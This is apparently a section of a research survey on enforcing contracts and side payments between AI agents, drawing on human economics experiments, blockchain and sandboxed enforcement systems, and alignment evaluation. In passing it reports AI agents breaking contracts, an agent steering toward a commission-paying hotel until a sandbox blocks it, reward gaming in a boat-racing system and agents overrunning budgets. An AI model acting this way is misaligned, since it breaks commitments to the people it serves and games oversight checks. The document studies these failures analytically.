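| Game | Cooperation without offers | Cooperation with offers | Both cooperated after equilibrium offers |
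|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.8% | 53.9% | 54% |
| 2 | 17.5% | 68.1% | 60% |
| 3 | 10.8% | 42.9% | 29% |

The middle columns count individual choices. The last column counts pairs, and includes only those whose offers were consistent with an equilibrium in which both cooperate.

### Why certain payment was not enough

Many pairs of players never made suitable offers. Of the 1,200 pairs of offers in the three games, 632 were in the equilibrium range. Including some outside that range, about 68 per cent of the pairs of offers made it worthwhile to cooperate if the other player did.

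Even with suitable offers, the players still had to trust each other. In Game 1, mutual cooperation pays 40 cents to the first player and 52 to the second, and mutual defection pays 28 and 24. If the first player offers 12 cents and the second offers 16, the dilemma becomes something like a Stag Hunt. Each player then does 4 cents better by cooperating if the other cooperates, but 4 cents better by defecting if the other defects.

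Theory still rules out mutual defection here, but the argument is subtle. If the second player expected both to defect, he would expect to get 24 cents. He could do better by offering 21, which would make cooperation the first player's best choice whatever the second player did. He could then defect, collect 60, pay the 21 and keep 39. So he would not have offered 16 if he had expected mutual defection, and the first player could in principle infer this from the offer. Charness and colleagues doubted that people would reason this way, although they had recruited students with high grades or degrees in mathematics or science.

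Theory makes a less definite prediction for Game 3. Mutual defection was also consistent with equilibrium after more than three quarters of the suitable offers, so the low rate of cooperation only partly contradicts the prediction.

People also cared how much an offer left them. Cooperation was 18 to 38 percentage points lower when at least one player would have earned the same by cooperating or defecting against a cooperator than when both would have earned more by cooperating. Charness and colleagues compare such an offer to a stingy one in the ultimatum game, where one person proposes how to divide a sum and the other can refuse, leaving both with nothing. A player who refuses a stingy offer gives up little and punishes the greedy proposer. The reward-transfer theorem depends on this kind of offer, since its proposer leaves the second player with −2 whether it signs or refuses. People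 might well turn that contract down even if every payment were certain.

Players cooperated most when their offers were equal. In Game 1, when both players offered the same amount and neither was left indifferent, both cooperated in 94 per cent of cases, though there were only 17 such cases. Players were also more likely to cooperate when the payments narrowed the gap between their earnings, but only if they themselves benefited from this.

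The results suggest that unreliable payments could affect people more gradually than the theory of selfish players implies. With offers of 12 and 16 in Game 1, mutual cooperation remains an equilibrium if more than 75 per cent of payments arrive. But among offers that made cooperation an equilibrium, each additional cent raised the recipient's chance of cooperating by three to four percentage points. If one payment in ten failed, an offer of 16 would be worth 14.4 on average, and the recipient's chance of cooperating might fall by about five to seven percentage points. This assumes that people treat a risky payment like a smaller certain one, which the experiment did not test.

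### Promises, fines and both together

In *Covenants with and without a Sword*, Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) studied whether people can manage a shared resource when no outside authority enforces their agreements. In each round, every participant divided tokens between the shared resource and a safe investment. Heavy investment in the shared resource lowered everyone's return, much as too many boats deplete a fishery.

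Ostrom (1998), in *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons*, summarizes this line of experiments. These are the average joint earnings when each person had 25 tokens per round, as a share of the highest possible:

| What the group could do | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|
| Neither talk nor impose fines | −3% |
| Impose fines, without talking | 39% |
| Talk before every round, without fines | 62% |
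| Talk once, then impose fines | 85% |
| Agree on a plan and its fines (groups that did so) | 93% |
| Agree on a plan and its fines (groups that did not) | 56% |

Talking helped a great deal, even though in theory selfish players ignore promises that nobody enforces. It helped both when people had 25 tokens each and when they had only 10 and less to gain by cheating. With 10 tokens, groups that couldn't talk earned 37 per cent of the maximum, while those that talked before every round earned nearly all of it. Participants broke their agreements in only 19 of 368 decisions (5 per cent) with 10 tokens, and in 13 per cent of decisions with 25.

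Participants kept their promises even though they learned only the group's total investment and couldn't tell who had cheated. When the total was too high, they scolded the unknown offender at the next meeting, and the offender often returned to the agreed amount.

Fines brought less benefit than the table suggests. A participant paid a fee of 5 to 20 cents to fine someone else 10 to 80 cents. The fees and fines together wiped out the gains in groups that could impose fines but not talk, and reduced the 85 per cent in groups that had talked once to 69 per cent. Under a reward-transfer contract, the fine would go to the other players, so the group would lose only the fee. Some participants also took revenge by fining people who had invested little and whom they suspected of having fined them.

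One discussion plus fines left 69 per cent, only slightly more than the 62 per cent from repeated discussion alone. The comparison is imperfect because the groups that could impose fines saw what each member had invested. The best result, 93 per cent, came from four groups that chose their own plan and fines, with a defection rate of 4 per cent. Two other groups could have done the same but adopted no agreement, and their defection rate was 42 per cent. Since the groups made this choice themselves, those that reached an agreement may have been more cooperative to begin with.

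Later experiments cast further doubt on the value of fines. *Communication trumps penalties in new study of social-ecological systems*, a 2010 report on work by Ostrom and others at Arizona State and Indiana universities, describes a similar result from a computer game in which participants moved figures around a screen to gather a shared resource. In *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance*, people did not cooperate more when they could punish one another, whether or not they could also make informal agreements. The agreements were much more effective and worked without punishment.

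In Ostrom's experiments, someone who was fined could not refuse to pay. Collection was therefore guaranteed, and the experiments tested whether people would spend their own money to fine others. A selfish participant would leave that expense to someone else. Many people did pay to impose fines, and they imposed more when fining was cheap and when each cent they spent cost the offender more.

### Reciprocity and the choice of partners

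People may also enforce a deal by returning good treatment for good and bad for bad, which economists call reciprocity. In *Reciprocity as a Contract Enforcement Device*, Fehr, Kirchsteiger and Gachter (1997) found that when only one side of the market could respond to the other, the effect of reciprocity varied with the details of the financial incentives. When both sides could respond, contracts could secure substantially more from people, and the gains from trade rose considerably.

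The sale in which the buyer pays 4 after delivery shows why a second response can matter. A selfish buyer won't pay unless forced to, though a grateful one may. Now suppose that a cheated seller can spend 1 to make the buyer lose 10. A selfish seller wouldn't do this, because the deal is over. But suppose half of all sellers are angry enough to do it, and buyers can't tell which ones. A buyer who withholds payment then saves 4 but loses 5 on average, so even a selfish buyer pays, and the selfish sellers get paid too.

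*Relational Contracts and the Nature of Market Interactions* (Brown, Falk and Fehr, 2004) compared a market where a third party enforced contracts with one where nobody did. Without enforcement, most trades began with a private offer to a particular partner, and the two shared the gains equally. If one supplied poor work, the other ended the relationship. In successful long-term relationships, effort was high from the beginning.

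Brown and colleagues found that when contracts were enforced, people made most of their offers publicly, traded once and didn't care with whom. Long-term relationships and the sharing of gains disappeared. Enforcement therefore changed who benefited as well as how people traded. These results fit the theory of self-enforcing agreements, in which each party must have something to lose by cheating.

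The threat to end a relationship was probably strong in this market, because more people wanted to supply work than could find a buyer for it. A supplier who lost a buyer might have had trouble finding another. The threat would be weaker in a market where cheats can easily replace their partners.

Enforcement can also leave part of a market's problem unsolved. *Reputation and Credit Market Formation* examines how legal enforcement and long-term relationships interact in a laboratory credit market. Lenders in this market risk default because no law forces borrowers to repay, and they also know less than borrowers about the projects they finance. A court that collected every debt would remove the borrower's option not to repay, but it would not by itself reveal to lenders which projects are risky.

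### From people to AI agents

The experiments with people separate influences that AI studies often combine. Wyse and colleagues' trading game, for example, combines enforcement, negotiation and a written record. Ostrom's groups could talk, impose fines or do both, so the results give some idea of what each contributes. Charness and colleagues recorded offers and responses separately, which shows how much cooperation people lost after they had made suitable offers. Brown and colleagues let people choose their partners, whereas most experiments on AI contracts assign them. Enforcement may have effects in an open market that don't appear when the researcher assigns partners.

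Some early evidence suggests that results about shared resources carry over to software. In Ostrom's experiments where participants couldn't talk to or fine each other, groups invested more until returns collapsed, then cut back and started again. She describes simulations by Peter Deadman (1997), who programmed artificial agents with rules of thumb like those the participants used. The agents went through similar cycles and earned similar average returns. But Deadman reproduced only this basic game, so his simulations don't show whether artificial agents would keep promises.

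People's promises depend partly on motives that a software agent may lack. Fehr and Gächter (1998) conclude from several kinds of experiment that many people will pay to reward kindness and punish hostility. They do so even when they are anonymous and the experimenter can't see what each person chose, so concern for reputation is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Ostrom's *Beyond Markets and States* (2009) gives trust a central role in explaining how people cope with social dilemmas. By contrast, four of the five language models in Huang and colleagues' study put little or no weight on the joint payoff when they had no contract.

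Software agents also differ from people in how easily they can change identity. Brown and colleagues' participants could punish a bad partner only because they could recognize that person in later rounds. Ostrom's participants sat facing one another, so even a cheat nobody had identified heard the group's scolding. A software agent may be able to return under a new account, and its owner can replace the model behind an old one. This difference matters less for Charness and colleagues' results, because their participants were anonymous and kept changing partners.

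Participants also have years of experience with contracts and courts. They may keep promises in the laboratory because breaking them elsewhere has usually had consequences, and they have good reason to trust the researchers to pay them what they are owed. Language models learn about contracts and courts from text, but how often they break agreements varies so much with their instructions that researchers can't assume they have learned the same habits.

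Unenforced agreements probably achieve less among selfish agents than the human results suggest. Guaranteed payments may have a larger effect, since a selfish agent has no reason to turn down a profitable offer out of resentment. Mistakes in reasoning could still reduce cooperation, as they probably did among Tewolde and colleagues' models. Humans and language models can behave very differently when a contract is weak. In the hold-up experiments, most human sellers invested under the escapable option, but no language model did.

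## Systems built to enforce contracts between software agents

In most of the experiments with AI agents, the simulator collected whatever a contract required. Agents with different owners need another way to enforce contracts, and researchers have designed several. A smart contract is a blockchain program that holds the parties' money and pays it out when set conditions are met. Ciliberto and colleagues designed Proof-Carrying Contracts, which release a fee once an agent proves it has done the work. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) gives agents budgets and stops those that exceed them. *Quantifying Trust* (2026) describes an escrow in which an evaluator checks the work before the contractor gets the fee. Each system does some of the four jobs of enforcement and leaves the rest to someone else.

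| System | Observing | Judging | Collecting | Preventing escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smart contract | Reads its own ledger; a reporting service supplies other facts | Runs its code as written | Pays out locked funds | Relies on the computers that keep the ledger |
| Proof-Carrying Contracts | Logs the agent's actions; outside services report the results | Checks a formal proof; an agreed expert rules on matters of opinion | Pays out locked funds | Isolates the agent; relies on the host machine |
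| Agent Contracts | Counts text processed, calls and time | Compares the count with the budget | Collects nothing | Blocks further calls |
| Escrow with an evaluator | Relies on the evaluator | Relies on the evaluator | Pays out locked funds | Holds the fee until the evaluator rules |

### Locked money and outside facts

Because nobody can sue a software agent, *The Agent Economy* (2026) proposes using a smart contract as the agreement, the escrow and the court. An agent that wants a computation done deposits the payment in the contract. Another agent does the computation and submits a cryptographic proof that it is complete. The contract checks the proof and releases the payment.

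Enforcement by a blockchain program suits contracts for computations, because the program can check the results itself. It can't check whether a parcel arrived or a translation reads well, so a service called an oracle has to report such facts to the blockchain. If the oracle makes a mistake, the program automatically acts on it and collects the wrong payment.

Locking up funds therefore guarantees that fines can be collected, but not that the contract will be enforced correctly. If both players in the Prisoner's Dilemma lock up the fine of 1.5, they cooperate only if the oracle misreports each player's action less than one time in six, because wrongful fines weaken a contract as much as missed ones do.

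Some escrow designs use an oracle only when the parties disagree. *Side Contract Commitment Attacks on Blockchains* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) describes one in which the buyer locks up the price before the seller sends the goods. If the buyer accepts them, the program pays the seller. To reject them, the buyer must add a deposit. The seller can then give up, or add an equal deposit and call in the oracle. The party the oracle finds honest gets its deposit back and receives the price. If the oracle errs with probability γ and each deposit equals the price x, being honest earns a party at least x(1 − 2γ) more than any deviation. For a price of 4 and an oracle that is wrong 10 per cent of the time, the margin is 3.2. Honest parties never have to pay for the oracle, but they still depend on it because the possibility of calling it in deters cheating.

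A smart contract also applies its code as written, even if its programmers meant something else. The attacker who robbed the DAO in June 2016 exploited such a mismatch. Landis and Schwartzbach put the loss at about 60 million dollars, somewhat more than Singh and Chopra did. Collection worked, since the program had the money and paid it out, but the money went to the wrong person. The fork that reversed the theft split the blockchain into Ethereum and Ethereum Classic. Programmers can prove mathematically that a contract's code matches its specification, but this is laborious, and Landis and Schwartzbach reported in 2023 that the vast majority of smart contracts had no such proof.

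### The cost of rigid terms

A smart contract is difficult to change once it is on a blockchain. Köksal and Sarel warn in *The Smart Contracts Trilemma* that any harmful effect, accidental or intended, may therefore persist indefinitely, hurting society as well as the parties.

Vatiero (2024), in *The “Dark Side” of Smart Contracts*, accepts that smart contracts may be a cheaper way to govern a deal than ordinary contracts, but argues that they can raise costs when circumstances change and different terms would be more efficient. Suppose the seller's cost in the earlier sale rises from 3 to 6 after signing. The goods are worth only 5 to the buyer, so delivery would leave the two of them worse off by 1 in total than cancelling. Two people could agree to cancel over the phone. But if the seller has locked up a deposit of 3 that she forfeits by not delivering, she will deliver at a loss of 2,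 unless the code lets the parties cancel.

A clause that allows changes by mutual consent would solve this problem, but it could discourage work like that in Yao and colleagues' experiment, where sellers adapted the machine only under the option that ruled out any new deal. Rigid terms help in that situation but do harm in the sale, so designers have to judge which problem the parties are more likely to face. Even a rigid smart contract can't stop the parties from making a new deal outside it.

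Levy (2017), in *Book-Smart, Not Street-Smart*, objects that automatic enforcement ignores how people use contracts. Some couples agree to infidelity penalties that many courts won't enforce, in order to make clear what they expect of each other. Businesses leave terms vague so that a long relationship can adapt. People also choose not to enforce terms they could. Levy also notes that automation might help people who can't afford a court case get what they are owed under a contract. Her objections concern people with continuing relationships, so they apply less to software agents that trade once. They matter more when an agent signs on behalf of someone who expects some leniency.

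### Commitments that one player makes alone

A contract in the reward-transfer theorem takes effect only if every agent accepts it. On a public blockchain, however, a player can deploy a program that binds only that player, without the others' consent. *Game theory on the blockchain* (Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach, 2021) shows that such commitments can leave other players worse off.

A game can be modeled as a tree in which each fork belongs to a player, who chooses a branch, and the payoffs are at the tips. Before play begins, a player can use a smart contract to remove some of its own branches, as long as it keeps at least one at each of its forks. Everyone can read the contract and see which branches are gone. A player can therefore commit to a response that would hurt itself, which makes an otherwise empty threat credible.

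Suppose the first player in the Prisoner's Dilemma moves after seeing the second player's choice, and can also choose sabotage, which gives both players −10. Without a smart contract, the second player can ignore the threat of sabotage because carrying it out would hurt the first player too, so both defect and get −2 each. With a smart contract, the first player can deploy a program that defects if the second player cooperates and commits sabotage if the second player defects. The second player then cooperates, because −3 is better than −10, and the first player gets 0. The second player is worse off than before, even though it never agreed to the contract. The joint payoff has risen from −4 to −3, so a researcher who measured only total reward would count this extortion as an improvement.

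When both players can deploy programs, going first is never a disadvantage, because the first player's program can respond to the second player's and punish that player for choosing the wrong one. Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach give an efficient method for solving games with two such programs when players can see all earlier moves. They also prove that the general problem is PSPACE-hard, so computer scientists don't expect to find an efficient method for it. An agent may therefore be unable to work out whether a contract is safe to sign when others can deploy more programs.

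Landis and Schwartzbach found a weakness of this kind in an escrow for digital files. The seller publishes a hash, a short code computed from the file, and both parties make deposits. If the buyer rejects the file, the escrow program recomputes the hash. If the hashes match, the seller gets the price and the buyer loses its deposit. The program needs no oracle, but it can't check whether the file is what the buyer wanted.

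The seller can deploy a second program that withholds the file unless the buyer first commits to rejecting it. Suppose the file is worth 5 to the buyer, the price is 4 and the deposit is 0.5. A buyer who refuses to commit gets no file and ends with 0, while one who commits receives the file but loses the deposit, ending with 0.5 instead of the 1 an honest sale would have brought. The seller earns no more than in an honest sale, so the attack requires a seller who is willing to harm the buyer without gaining from it, as Landis and Schwartzbach assume. In this version, a deposit above 1 would make the buyer refuse. In a fuller version of the same design, the seller can make the threat with a deposit of any size.

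The escrow with an oracle withstands these attacks, whichever party deploys a program first. Landis and Schwartzbach explain that the oracle weakens the seller's threat and removes the seller's reason to provoke a false rejection. An escrow that relies on an outsider can be safer than one that relies only on code, if the outsider is usually right and doesn't take bribes.

### Payment on a formal proof

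Proof-Carrying Contracts cover actions outside a blockchain, such as booking a hotel. In Ciliberto and colleagues' example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa, and locks up a 300-euro fee. The contract limits travel spending to 2,000 euros and allows only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10. An AI model rates the hotels using a prompt that both sides agreed on in advance.

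The agent runs inside a program called the Airlock, which controls its tools. Before each action, the agent must supply a formal proof that the action will respect every clause, whatever the outside services do in response. The Airlock works out what the agent has to prove, checks the proof and carries out the action only if the proof is correct. The agent does most of the work, because finding a proof can be hard while checking one is routine.

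Ciliberto and colleagues give the example of an agent trying to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission. The hotel has no rating yet, so no valid proof exists and the Airlock blocks the booking. The agent asks for a rating and gets 5, then asks again and gets the same recorded answer. It then books a different hotel, which is rated 8. When the agent claims its fee early, the Airlock rejects the claim because the visa is still pending. Once the agent has booked all three nights and the consulate has granted the visa, the agent proves both facts and the Airlock releases the 300 euros. Unlike the buyer in the earlier sale, the family can't withhold the fee. If the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass, the family gets its money back.

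According to the theorems, the clauses hold from the start of the contract until it closes, whatever the agent tries. Settlement begins only if the agent has met the goal, and if there is a deadline, settlement or termination begins by that date. However, an honest agent may still go unpaid, because the fee returns to the client if the agent finishes the work but can't find the required proof in time. The theorems also don't guarantee that a payment service will complete a transfer the Airlock has ordered.

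These results hold whether or not the agent is honest, provided that the proof checker accepts only valid proofs, the Airlock runs as designed, and the agent has no way around it. A third party that both sides trust can operate the Airlock. Ciliberto and colleagues also say that anyone may host it, because both sides can use remote attestation to check which software the machine is running before they sign. This makes it harder for a dishonest operator to change the program, but the parties must then trust the technology behind the check. A host could still switch the machine off with the fee locked inside, preventing both payment and refund.

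The Airlock's records must also describe the world correctly. Suppose the contract counts a night as booked once the hotel has issued a confirmation. The agent can then collect its fee even if the hotel has since canceled. The parties could require that the room still be available, but they would need current information from the hotel to check this.

A correct proof is also little use if the contract leaves out something important. Ciliberto and colleagues imagine a contract that requires a flight and a hotel but doesn't require their dates to match. The agent could satisfy every clause and collect its fee for a useless trip. They suggest using AI systems to explain draft clauses in plain language and search for such gaps before anyone signs. Ratings create a similar risk, since a hotel could write its description to win a high score from the model.

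So far the system has mathematical results but no published test of its practical value. Ciliberto and colleagues propose measuring whether contracts capture what people want, and whether agents can find proofs in time and without using too many resources. They say these tests must count completed work as well as violations, because a system that rejected every action would never break a contract.

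### Budgets and automatic termination

Ye and Tan's system addresses a simpler failure. They cite a report of a research system, deployed in late 2025, in which two of four agents got stuck asking each other for clarification. The agents ran for eleven days before anyone noticed, and the bill was 47,000 dollars. An Agent Contract limits an agent's time, money, calls and tokens (the small units of text that a language model processes), and sets criteria for success. A monitor adds up what the agent uses and ends the contract when the agent reaches a limit.

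The monitor receives a model call's token count only after the call ends, so it can't prevent a single large call from exceeding the budget. In one trial, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 by the time the monitor stopped it, and nobody owed compensation for the excess. Agent Contracts are closer to action commitments than to reward-transfer contracts, because they block an agent's next action but don't transfer anything to an injured party.

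That trial was one of 50 in which three agents researched a topic with a shared budget of 100,000 tokens. Ye and Tan report no violations of the rule that the agents' separate budgets must not add up to more than the shared one. The rule covers how the system divides the budget, so it held even when one agent overspent its share.

In a larger test with 70 coding problems, average use fell from 34,606 tokens without a contract to 3,461 with one. The success rate fell from 60.0 to 52.9 per cent, a difference that may be due to chance. But the contract allowed 50,000 tokens, far more than agents used on average with or without it. The agents with contracts also had at most three rounds of revision, compared with six for the others, and received regular updates on their remaining budget. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the reduction came from the token limit rather than from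 shorter revision or the updates.

### Evaluators, reputations and courts

Most work doesn't come with a formal proof of completion, so someone has to judge it. In *Quantifying Trust*, the contracted agent submits evidence, and an evaluator decides whether the escrow should release the fee or refund it. If a job requires the agent to handle the client's own money, such as converting currency, the agent must also post collateral. Withholding a small fee would do little to deter an agent that could keep a much larger sum.

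*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes a way to avoid checking every job. The agent deposits a stake before it starts, and the system treats the work as successful unless the client objects within a set period. To object, the client must deposit an equal amount. If software can't resolve the dispute, a panel of human experts or AI agents decides it, and a smart contract then releases or takes the stake. An error found after the objection period affects only the agent's reputation.

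Other systems do not handle the money themselves. *AESP* (2026) produces a commitment record signed by both parties and passes it to a separate settlement system, which holds the funds, verifies delivery and pays. If an agent proposes an action that would break its owner's rules, AESP sends it to a person for review, and the review request expires after 30 minutes by default. The signed record can show what the parties agreed to, but it does not set aside any money to compensate an injured party.

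When no one holds a deposit, an agent may have to rely on its partner's reputation. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, studied ERC-8004, a public system that gives agents identities and records reviews of them. Its designers intended it to work alongside payment methods such as x402, which lets software pay as part of an ordinary web request. By mid-May 2026, about three and a half months after its launch, ERC-8004 had more than 170,000 registered agents on three blockchains. Few were ready for business, and many of the reviews came from groups of fake reviewers:

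| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents with a valid file and a service to offer | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated fakes | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents left without a valid review once the fakes are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of manipulating a reputation, in US cents | 5.5 | 0.42 | 0.27 |

In Milgrom and colleagues' model, reputation works because a judge investigates each complaint and traders can't easily change their names. ERC-8004 had no comparable safeguards. Reviewers rarely linked their ratings to a transaction that others could verify, and a planned registry for independent checks of agents' work had not gone live. Xiong and colleagues' figures cover registrations and reviews, so they don't show how often agents fail to deliver or pay.

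For valuable deals, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that the parties name an arbitrator in advance and agree on standards of evidence and a cancellation period. These measures work only at human speed, so an agent could make many more deals before an arbitrator ruled on the first. The paper therefore recommends that an agent also get its owner's explicit approval before making an irreversible or high-value commitment.

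A court needs a person or company that it can hold to the contract. Under the US E-SIGN Act of 2000, a contract formed by software can be valid, provided that the software's action is legally attributable to the person to be bound. The Act doesn't settle when an owner is responsible for an agent that exceeded its instructions. Köksal and Sarel add that US legislators have changed commercial law to cover certain electronic records, while the European Union's Data Act imposes strict requirements on smart contracts that involve data sharing. Even with a valid contract, an injured party has to find the agent's owner and assets to collect. An ERC-8004 registration identifies a blockchain wallet, which may not reveal who controls it.

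## Judging alignment tools that rely on side payments

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. Researchers who propose side payments as an alignment tool claim that selfish agents will reach the best joint outcome if they can pay one another. The reasoning, according to Willis and colleagues, is that agents that maximize their own rewards also maximize the group's if each agent's incentives match the group's closely enough.

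Side payments are appealing because they don't depend on good intentions. Tewolde and colleagues point out that training a model to cooperate, or telling it to, works only if the developer or user wants a cooperative agent. They looked for arrangements that would also work among agents that care only about their own payoff. Willis and colleagues raise a similar objection to giving agents an extra internal reward for helping others, because a selfish agent may have no reason to adopt one. Side payments use only rewards the agents already earn.

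The claim is about conflicts between agents, not mistakes in what each agent pursues. OpenAI's boat-racing system collected points and never finished the race. If two such systems kept getting in each other's way, a contract might help both collect more points, but neither would finish the race.

### What guaranteed payments can establish

Guaranteeing every payment in a test shows whether a contract's incentives are enough to make agents cooperate under that condition. If the agents still don't cooperate, more reliable collection won't help.

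A successful result doesn't show that agents would pay if they had a choice. Nobody made the language models in ContractSim pay or deliver, and they broke up to 90 per cent of their supply contracts.

Success also doesn't show that guaranteed payments work better than a method that needs less enforcement. Tewolde and colleagues prove that contracts can sustain, in a subgame-perfect equilibrium, any outcome that every player prefers to a Nash equilibrium of the original game. They prove the same for mediation, and for repetition if the players are likely enough to meet again. Refusing every contract and defecting also remains an equilibrium under the paper's voting procedure, so guaranteed payment makes cooperation possible but doesn't ensure it.

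Payments are most useful when cooperation benefits only one side. In an example by Tewolde and colleagues, the first player gets 1 by looking after itself and 0 by helping, while its help is worth 10 to the second player. Simply repeating the game gives the first player no reason to help, because it would never gain by helping. If the second player commits to paying 5 for the help, both get 5.

Even this payment doesn't need a guarantee if the players meet repeatedly. Suppose the first player helps at every step until the second fails to pay. By keeping the 5 once, the second player would lose 5 at every later step, so it pays voluntarily if its discount factor δ is at least 1/2. If researchers compared guaranteed payments only with no payments, they would attribute to the guarantee a gain that voluntary payments could also have produced.

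Researchers need to test rival methods in the same games. When Tewolde and colleagues did this, contracts beat repetition in a mixed group of models but had almost no advantage after selection. In the Stag Hunt, which they added as a check, contracts were the only arrangement that didn't solve the problem for GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B. The team suggests that contracts may be too complicated for weaker models to reason about.

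### What each method assumes

The table shows which of the four enforcement jobs each method takes for granted. Outside a simulation, someone has to do every job marked "yes".

| Method | Observing | Judging | Collecting | Preventing escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-transfer contracts | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Payments set by the coco value | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sharing a fixed part of earnings | Yes, for earnings | Yes, for earnings | Yes | Yes |
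| Action commitments and mediation | Only who has agreed | No | No | Yes |
| Learned incentives | Yes, by the giver | By the giver | Only delivery of the reward | No |
| Gifts | No | No | Only delivery of the gift | No |
| Repeated dealings | Yes, by the partner | By the partner | No | Yes, through stable identities |

Agreements to share earnings seem easier to enforce than promises to act in a certain way, but someone still has to audit the agents' income. Willis and colleagues argue that promised actions can be harder to specify and enforce, and their agents make only one decision, before the game starts. The audit is needed because an agent that has promised away half its earnings can keep that half of any income it hides.

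*Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* uses no contracts but requires more observation than most contracts do. Each agent sets its rewards after seeing what every other agent did. In the basic version, each agent also knows the numerical parameters that determine the others' behavior and how learning changes those parameters. The researchers later replace this knowledge with estimates.

Gifts require the fewest assumptions about enforcement, because no agent owes anything. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone still has to give the agents a way to make gifts. But gifts can't replace a contract in a single deal between selfish agents.

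### From training reward to money

During training, a fine lowers the reward that the learning algorithm uses to adjust the agent. After deployment, developers often stop adjusting the agent, and a fine takes money from an account that probably belongs to the agent's owner. The fine then affects the agent's behavior only if instructions or later training make the agent respond to the owner's losses.

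An agent may keep cooperating even when the fine no longer makes cooperation worthwhile. Suppose a developer trains an agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma with a guaranteed fine of 1.5, then deploys it where the enforcer collects only 60 per cent of fines. The agent may still cooperate, because nothing teaches it to do otherwise. In a short test, this would look like success. But the owner could gain 0.1 per game by switching to an agent that defects, so cooperation might last only until owners noticed.

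The opposite can also happen if the fine deters the owner but not the agent. Suppose a company judges its purchasing agent by how much it earns in each deal and charges any fines to the legal department. The agent's score improves by 1 when it defects, however reliably the enforcer collects. If the company counts a share w of each fine against the agent's score, cooperation requires

w × p × t > 1.

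If the fine t is 1.5 and the enforcer always collects it, w must exceed 2/3. If the enforcer collects 90 per cent of fines, w must exceed 0.74. The company pays the whole fine, so it has a reason to raise w, but it must first notice that the agent's choices are causing the fines.

Money may also be a poor substitute for reward. In a simulation, a transfer of 1.5 lowers one agent's reward by exactly as much as it raises the other's. Tewolde and colleagues note that such transfers are often impossible in practice, for example when someone is attached to an item that would mean less to anyone else. The same dollar fine also deters a rich owner less than a poor one if both value the gain from defecting equally.

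Researchers could study this gap directly by training agents with guaranteed contract payments and then testing them without those payments. None of the contract experiments described so far did this. *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences* (Baker, 2020) came close, with agents that shared reward during training but not during the tests. But it used no contract, and the agents had no say in how much they shared. The amount changed randomly between training games, and each agent saw only an unreliable estimate of it.

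One game was a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs of the running example doubled and 4 added to each. During training, each round had a 90 per cent chance of being followed by another. Agents trained without sharing learned to defect every time, while those trained with it cooperated with each other even after the sharing stopped. These agents also defected more against a program that always defected than against one that always cooperated. In a three-player version, they usually treated a new opponent according to how they had seen it treat others.

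These results show that cooperation can outlast the transfers that helped produce it, but the conditions were favorable. The 90 per cent chance of another round put δ well above the 1/2 needed to sustain cooperation without transfers. In some training games, an agent also shared with nobody, so the test was more familiar than it would be to an agent that had always trained under an enforced contract. In a single deal, cooperation would no longer be an equilibrium once the transfers stopped.

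Agents did worst in the version most like a guaranteed contract, where teammates shared reward almost equally and knew exactly how much they shared. They never learned to answer defection with defection. Baker had expected uncertainty to help, because an agent that doesn't know whether another is a friend has to watch how the other behaves. Training with perfectly reliable payments may similarly give agents little practice in responding to partners that don't pay.

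### A test with weaker enforcement

A better test would keep the game and the contract the same and make enforcement gradually worse. The researcher would vary how often the enforcer detects a breach, how often it fines a cooperator by mistake, how much collateral it holds, how late it collects and how easily a debtor can escape. Phan and colleagues ran similar tests on MATE, a method in which agents encourage one another by exchanging tokens. Their tests included agents that broke the rules and messages that failed to arrive. MATE has no contracts, but the same approach would work for methods that do.

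In the running example, a player gains 1 by defecting. If the enforcer detects and collects from only 60 per cent of defectors, a fine of 1.5 is too small, and a fine of 1.7 is barely enough because it costs a defector 1.02 on average. The table shows what happens when other parts of enforcement get worse, assuming each player deposits the full fine.

| Conditions, with 60 per cent detection | Added cost of defecting | What selfish players do | Fine and deposit must exceed |
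|---|---|---|---|
| Fine of 1.5, no other problems | 0.90 | Defect | 1.67 |
| Fine of 1.7, no other problems | 1.02 | Cooperate | 1.67 |
| Fine of 1.7, and the enforcer wrongly fines 5% of cooperators | 0.94 | Defect | 1.82 |
| Fine of 1.7, collected one step late (δ = 0.95) | 0.97 | Defect | 1.75 |
| Fine of 1.7, and 10% of detected defectors withdraw their deposits in time | 0.92 | Defect | 1.85 |
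| Fine of 1.7, with all three problems | 0.79 | Defect | 2.15 |

Any one of these small problems ends cooperation at a fine of 1.7. A researcher would report success after testing only the second row, but failure after testing only the last. Reporting the point where cooperation stops is more useful, because a developer can compare it with the enforcement available.

Learning agents might stop cooperating earlier than the formula predicts. With a fine of 1.7 and no other problems, cooperating is better by only 0.02 per game, while any single defection is fined either 1.7 or nothing. An agent would need to defect about 7,000 times before the average difference was two standard errors from zero. With a fine of 3, cooperating would be better by 0.8, and about 14 defections would be enough. Researchers should therefore compare the point at which agents stop cooperating with the theoretical one,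 and train the agents long enough to detect the difference in payoff.

Evaluators should also run each test with two groups of agents, one trained with the test's level of enforcement and one trained with guaranteed payments. If only the second group cooperates, its behavior is probably a habit from training that its owner would have reason to change. If only the first group cooperates, agents trained with guaranteed payments have trouble adapting to weaker enforcement.

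The choice of partners also matters in this test. Sajja and colleagues define three suitable kinds. One always keeps the contract, one exploits partners that keep it, and one keeps it until the other side breaks it. An agent that performs well only with the first kind depends on its partners' honesty, which the contract was supposed to make unnecessary.

A fine large enough to deter selfish players may do little to compensate a player whose partner breaches anyway, perhaps because of a software fault. At a fine of 1.7 and 60 per cent detection, a cooperator with such a partner gets −3 from the game and 1.02 on average from the fine, for a total of −1.98. This is barely better than the −2 from mutual defection. The fine would have to be 3.33, almost twice the amount needed for deterrence, to give the cooperator the −1 it expected.

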